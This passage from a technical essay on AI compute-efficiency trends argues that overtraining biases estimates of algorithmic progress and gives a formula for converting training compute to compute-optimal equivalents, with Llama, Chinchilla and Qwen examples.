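For k they use the average of 0.168 from the three Llama families. Subtracting the contribution of compute from the progress of leading models leaves a rise in b of about 0.30 a year. Dividing by k and taking the exponential gives the annual saving:

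e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

Epoch AI's summary of the work gives the same sixfold figure. The range across the three families is 1× to 50×. Following the models with the best methods, instead of the most capable ones, gives 9×. Estimating k from all models at once gives 2.7× to 3.5×, but that estimate counts some of the benefit of better methods as an effect of compute.

Neither MIRI nor Ho and colleagues correct for overtraining, and this omission probably makes progress look slower than it was in both analyses. In MIRI's data, the first model to reach a level is often a large flagship, while the later models that match it with less training compute tend to be small and heavily overtrained. By the earlier calculation, overtraining increased the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B by about 7% and multiplied Llama 3 8B's by 5.5.

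The bias affects Ho and colleagues' estimate partly through k. Within each Llama family, Meta mostly enlarged the model and kept the amount of data about the same. Enlarging an overtrained small model is an unusually good use of compute, so k comes out too high and too little of the progress is credited to better methods. Replacing the compute of the smallest and largest models in each family with that of their compute-optimal equivalents lowers the average k from 0.168 to about 0.134. With the same rise in b, the annual saving becomes about 9× instead of 6×.

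Rising overtraining among the leading models would add to this. Under the corrected law, an increase from 214 to 670 tokens per parameter hides a 1.8-fold improvement in methods. The effect may be smaller now, since the ratio has stopped rising for some flagship models.

Other errors push these estimates up. Newer models may have seen more of the test questions or been trained for the benchmarks. Reasoning and distillation also raise scores without adding to the recorded training compute. Including distilled models changed Ho and colleagues' estimate only from about 6× to 5×. MIRI includes distilled models because it expects anyone catching up to use whatever models already exist. If these errors are larger than the error from overtraining, correcting only for overtraining could move MIRI's figure further from the truth.

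However, the corrected figure is more relevant to compute thresholds. A developer who wants a dangerous ability with as little training compute as possible, and doesn't plan to serve many users, has no reason to overtrain.

### Converting to compute-optimal equivalents

Forecasters can remove the bias by replacing each model's training compute with that of an equally good compute-optimal model before they fit the trend. The equal-loss calculation used earlier for Llama 3 gives this figure, and it reduces to one formula. As in the calculation of serving costs, let q be the size penalty times α, divided by the data penalty times β. Then

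C* = C × q^(1/α) × ((α + β)/(α + βq))^(1/α + 1/β)

C is the actual compute and C* is the compute-optimal equivalent. A compute-optimal model has q = 1, so C* equals C. Llama 3 8B has q = 5.2, so its C* is 18% of C.

Chinchilla and Llama 3 8B illustrate how the correction changes a trend. They have similar MMLU scores and came out about two years apart.

| | Chinchilla (2022) | Llama 3 8B (2024) | Apparent gain |
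|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70B | 8B | 8.8× |
| Parameters, compute-optimal equivalent | 73B | 34B | 2.2× |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 7.2 × 10²³ | 0.8× |
| Training compute, compute-optimal equivalent (FLOP) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²³ | 4.5× |

From the raw numbers, one forecaster would conclude that models had become nearly nine times as efficient, and another that they had become slightly less efficient. After the correction, size falls by 2.2× and compute by 4.5×, or about 2.1× a year. These two figures are consistent, since the size of a compute-optimal model grows roughly as the square root of its compute. A single benchmark can't establish the rate, and the Llama score includes the benefit of fine-tuning.

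The correction requires the parameter count (N) and number of training tokens (D) for every model, which limits it to open-weight models with published token counts. For a closed model, the forecaster would have to assume a ratio of tokens to parameters, and the resulting trend would partly reflect that assumption.

The correction also needs a scaling law that holds far beyond the optimum. For Llama 3 8B, the five fitted laws compared earlier give estimates of excess compute from 1.2 to 5.6 times. With the lowest estimate, the gain over Chinchilla would almost disappear. Better methods leave the correction valid if they shrink the size and data penalties in the same proportion, because q then stays the same. If a method mainly helps models learn more from each token, q rises, and a forecaster who keeps the old coefficients will correct too little.

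Overtraining is even harder to correct for in mixture-of-experts models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven months apart, and their base models score about the same on benchmarks, but the newer one, a mixture of experts, took 11 times less training compute. Correcting both for overtraining raises the efficiency gain to about 26× if the size penalty depends on total parameters, and to about 120× if it depends on active parameters. Under either assumption, the raw figure is too low. But most leading open models are now mixtures of experts, so until someone fits a scaling law to heavily overtrained models of this kind, forecasters can estimate the direction of the error in the recent trend much better than its size.
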